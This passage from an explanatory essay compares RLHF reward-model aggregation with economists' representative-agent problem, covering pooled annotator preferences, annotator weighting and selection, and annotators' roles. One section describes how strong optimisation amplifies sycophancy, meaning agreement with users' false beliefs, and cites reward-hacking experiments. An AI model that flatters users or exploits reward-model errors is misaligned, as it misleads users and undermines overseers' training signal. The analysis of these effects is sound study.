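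Suppose half of the annotators score answer A above answer B by 4, and the other half score it below B by 1. The average gap is 1.5. The first half pick A 98% of the time and the second half 27%, so the pooled share is 63% and the reward model fits a gap of only 0.51. If every gap were a fifth as large, the average would be 0.30 and the model would fit 0.28, because the logistic curve relating gaps to choice shares is nearly straight for small gaps. Pooling therefore distorts the result little when annotators' preferences are mild compared with their own inconsistency. The parallel with Gorman is an inference, but Halpern and colleagues make the underlying point about annotators, that pooled shares can't reliably show which answer has the highest average utility unless the curve is a straight line.

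### The average annotator exists but is hard to find

Since annotators judge the same answers, the relevant part of Jackson and Yariv's work is their case of common alternatives. Their impossibility result for that case concerns narrow families of utility functions, such as Grace's and Hugh's, which differ only in one number. A reward model isn't confined to such a family. If annotator $i$ gives answer $y$ the score $r_i(x, y)$, the average annotator's score is

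$$\bar r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x, y),$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. This is just another score for each answer, and a flexible enough network can represent it. Jackson and Yariv don't discuss reward models, so this step extends their argument.

Even a rigid model can sometimes represent the average annotator. In the earlier example with detail and humour, 70% of annotators had weights of 5 and −1 and the other 30% had weights of −2 and 1. Their average weights are 2.9 and −0.4, which give answer E a score of 1.3 and answer D a score of 0, matching everyone's preference for E. The linear model could have used these weights, but fitting it to the pairwise picks produced different ones, which put D above E.

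Shirali and colleagues give a reason for aiming at the average. Comparisons reveal only differences between a person's scores, so adding a constant to one group's scores should not change the target. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages meet this requirement. Max-min fails it, as in the Pell Grant example, and so does multiplying people's utilities together.

A typical economy has no representative consumer, but if one exists, economists can recover its preferences from total demand. The average annotator exists whenever each annotator has scores and developers have chosen the weights and units, though developers can't recover its scores from pooled choices. Shirali and colleagues caution that in some cases people may not have a definite score for each answer.

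The average annotator also predicts the group's choices poorly. In the example with gaps of 4 and −1, someone with the average gap of 1.5 would pick A 82% of the time, but the group picks it 63% of the time. An agent that matches the group's choices has a gap of 0.51, so predicting those choices and measuring the group's welfare require different representative agents.

Linking each annotator's picks helps to find the average. Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled share of picks by

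$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is annotator $i$'s score gap, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. The variance measures disagreement, and developers can estimate it from pairs of picks made by the same person. In the example, the formula predicts 52%, which is closer to the true 63% than the uncorrected 82% but now too low, because the two groups are so far apart.

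Developers could recover the average by collecting a pick from every type of annotator on every pair. But Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a broad class of methods that train the language model directly can do this only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. To use those pairs, developers would have to fit a reward model to each type and average the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe research on using the time annotators spend on a comparison as a sign of how strongly they feel.

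### How much each person counts

Richer people have more influence on a representative consumer because they buy more. Reward model training counts every comparison once, so an annotator who makes 200 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who makes 20. In the A, B, C example, 60% of annotators ranked A first, but A could beat B only if that group supplied more than two thirds of the comparisons. If each of them makes twice as many comparisons as each of the other annotators, they supply 75% and A wins. The winner changes although no annotator's opinion has, just as nobody's tastes changed when £100 moved from Ben to Ann.

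Developers can also give someone's preferences zero weight by not selecting that person as an annotator. Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, it tended to reject people who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

A redistribution of income has two counterparts in pooled value learning. If developers change who annotates and refit the reward model, its scores will change, much as the fitted worker's elasticity changed after the tax cut. If the annotators stay the same but a different group of people starts using the chatbot, the scores won't change, though they may now be wrong for the users. In a market, a transfer changes what people buy, so the problem shows up in the sales figures, but developers have to collect new comparisons to notice that the scores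 no longer fit the users.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tests the first kind of change. Models fine-tuned on women's feedback were less toxic than those fine-tuned on men's, and models fine-tuned on liberals' feedback were more emotionally aware than those fine-tuned on conservatives'. The differences were small (about 0.035 and 0.049) but consistent across seven model architectures. They were also specific to the trait being rated, since training on women's judgements of toxicity had no measurable effect on emotional awareness.

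The number of annotators from each group doesn't fully determine whose views a model reflects, however. In a study of content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models were least aligned with the largest demographic group in the annotator pool (169 people). Models from different organisations showed nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the bias may come from the text they learned from before fine-tuning. A representative consumer has no equivalent of this earlier training, but a fine-tuned language model keeps some of its effects unless the penalty for drifting from the original model is very weak. Feedback can still shift a model's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models trained with RLHF moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people.

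### Searching far from the data

Rawat describes economics as an "inference culture", which tries to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", which tries to act in it. An economist predicting the effect of a small tax applies the fitted agent to prices close to those in the data. RLHF searches for high-scoring answers among everything the language model could write, including kinds of answer that annotators have rarely or never compared. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons and still mislead training, because training moves towards answers whose scores are too high.

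Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far training shifts a model's behaviour. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. For the best policy under the usual penalty, the frequency of the trait changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]},$$

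where both the covariance and the average are over answers from the starting model. The exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high scores.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Answers that correct the user score 0, and 99% of the agreeing answers score −0.5. The remaining 1% score 3, because annotators have seen too few of them for the reward model to learn accurate scores. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and with $\tau = 1$ training reduces their frequency from 20% to 17%. With $\tau = 0.25$, it raises their frequency to more than 99%. The reward model's average error is small in both cases, but strong optimisation makes the answers with wrongly high scores much more frequent.

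Some recent evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that behaviour drifted as a result in every configuration they tried. Their test used best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, according to *CriticHack* (2026), which applies the same prediction to full training of robot policies. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which the true quality of answers first rises with optimisation and then falls. It also notes that reward models that perform similarly on the training data can give sharply different scores to the trained model's answers.

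A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared several reward models by training a small language model on each. A perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little produced a worse language model than some less accurate ones did, because small differences in score give training a weak signal.

These findings concern reward model errors in general. Errors from pooling plausibly grow in the same way, since the formula depends only on the scores and not on why they are wrong, but this is an inference. Developers also have an advantage over economists, because they can ask annotators to compare the trained model's own answers, while economists can't observe demand under a tax that no government has introduced. But these new comparisons also change which alternatives each answer is compared with,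 so they can change the Borda ranking.

### What annotation is for

Whether a difference between the reward model and the average annotator is an error depends on why developers asked annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. He doesn't apply the economists' idea of aggregation bias to these roles, so what the bias means under each is an inference. In the earlier example, seven of the ten annotators picked answer A and three picked B.

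In the extension role, annotators make the judgements that the designers would have made if they had time. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The target here is close to a single person, so developers can reasonably treat annotators as one agent and their disagreements as mistakes. If the designers prefer B, the seven are wrong and the designers can overrule them. Aggregation bias is then the distance between the fitted scores and the designers' own judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that independent errors with a mean of zero average out as developers combine more judgements, but a shift affecting everyone can pass into the reward model and then the trained model. Such a shift would occur if tired annotators all started to prefer short answers.

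In the evidence role, annotators help designers find something out. A question about a safe dose of medicine, for example, has one correct answer. If eleven annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But if the three who disagree with the majority are pharmacists, the majority is probably wrong. Bias here means a mistake the annotators share, and it doesn't matter whether their tastes are typical of the population.

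Annotators can also provide evidence about a community's views, such as whether people find certain song lyrics offensive. They are then a sample, as in an opinion poll, and the seven-to-three split is the finding. This case is closest to the economists' problem, because the sample may contain too many people of one kind and a single score can hide the disagreement. Coyne recommends keeping the percentages here instead of a majority verdict. Even then, training with a weak penalty can almost remove the minority's answer, as it did earlier with these ten annotators.

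In the authority role, annotators decide the matter, like a small legislature. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. He argues that a lone annotator lacks this authority, but that a group can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developers agree to be bound by its decisions.

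This group's decision may have no correct answer, and the three who picked B may simply have lost a vote. The procedure can still be unfair. An annotator who makes twice as many comparisons gets twice as many votes, and developers can change the winner by adding a third answer. Rejecting annotators who disagree with the designers removes the independence that gives annotators their authority. An accurate estimate of average utility wouldn't fix these problems. Coyne adds that people on the losing side have more reason to accept majority rule if they vote on many issues and sometimes win, but a permanent minority of annotators may never win.

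Most chatbots have to handle questions of all these kinds. Coyne therefore recommends a separate annotation process for each quality, with different annotators, instructions and ways of combining their judgements. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality when two conflict, and Coyne leaves open whether those weights should come from designers, evidence or a representative group.
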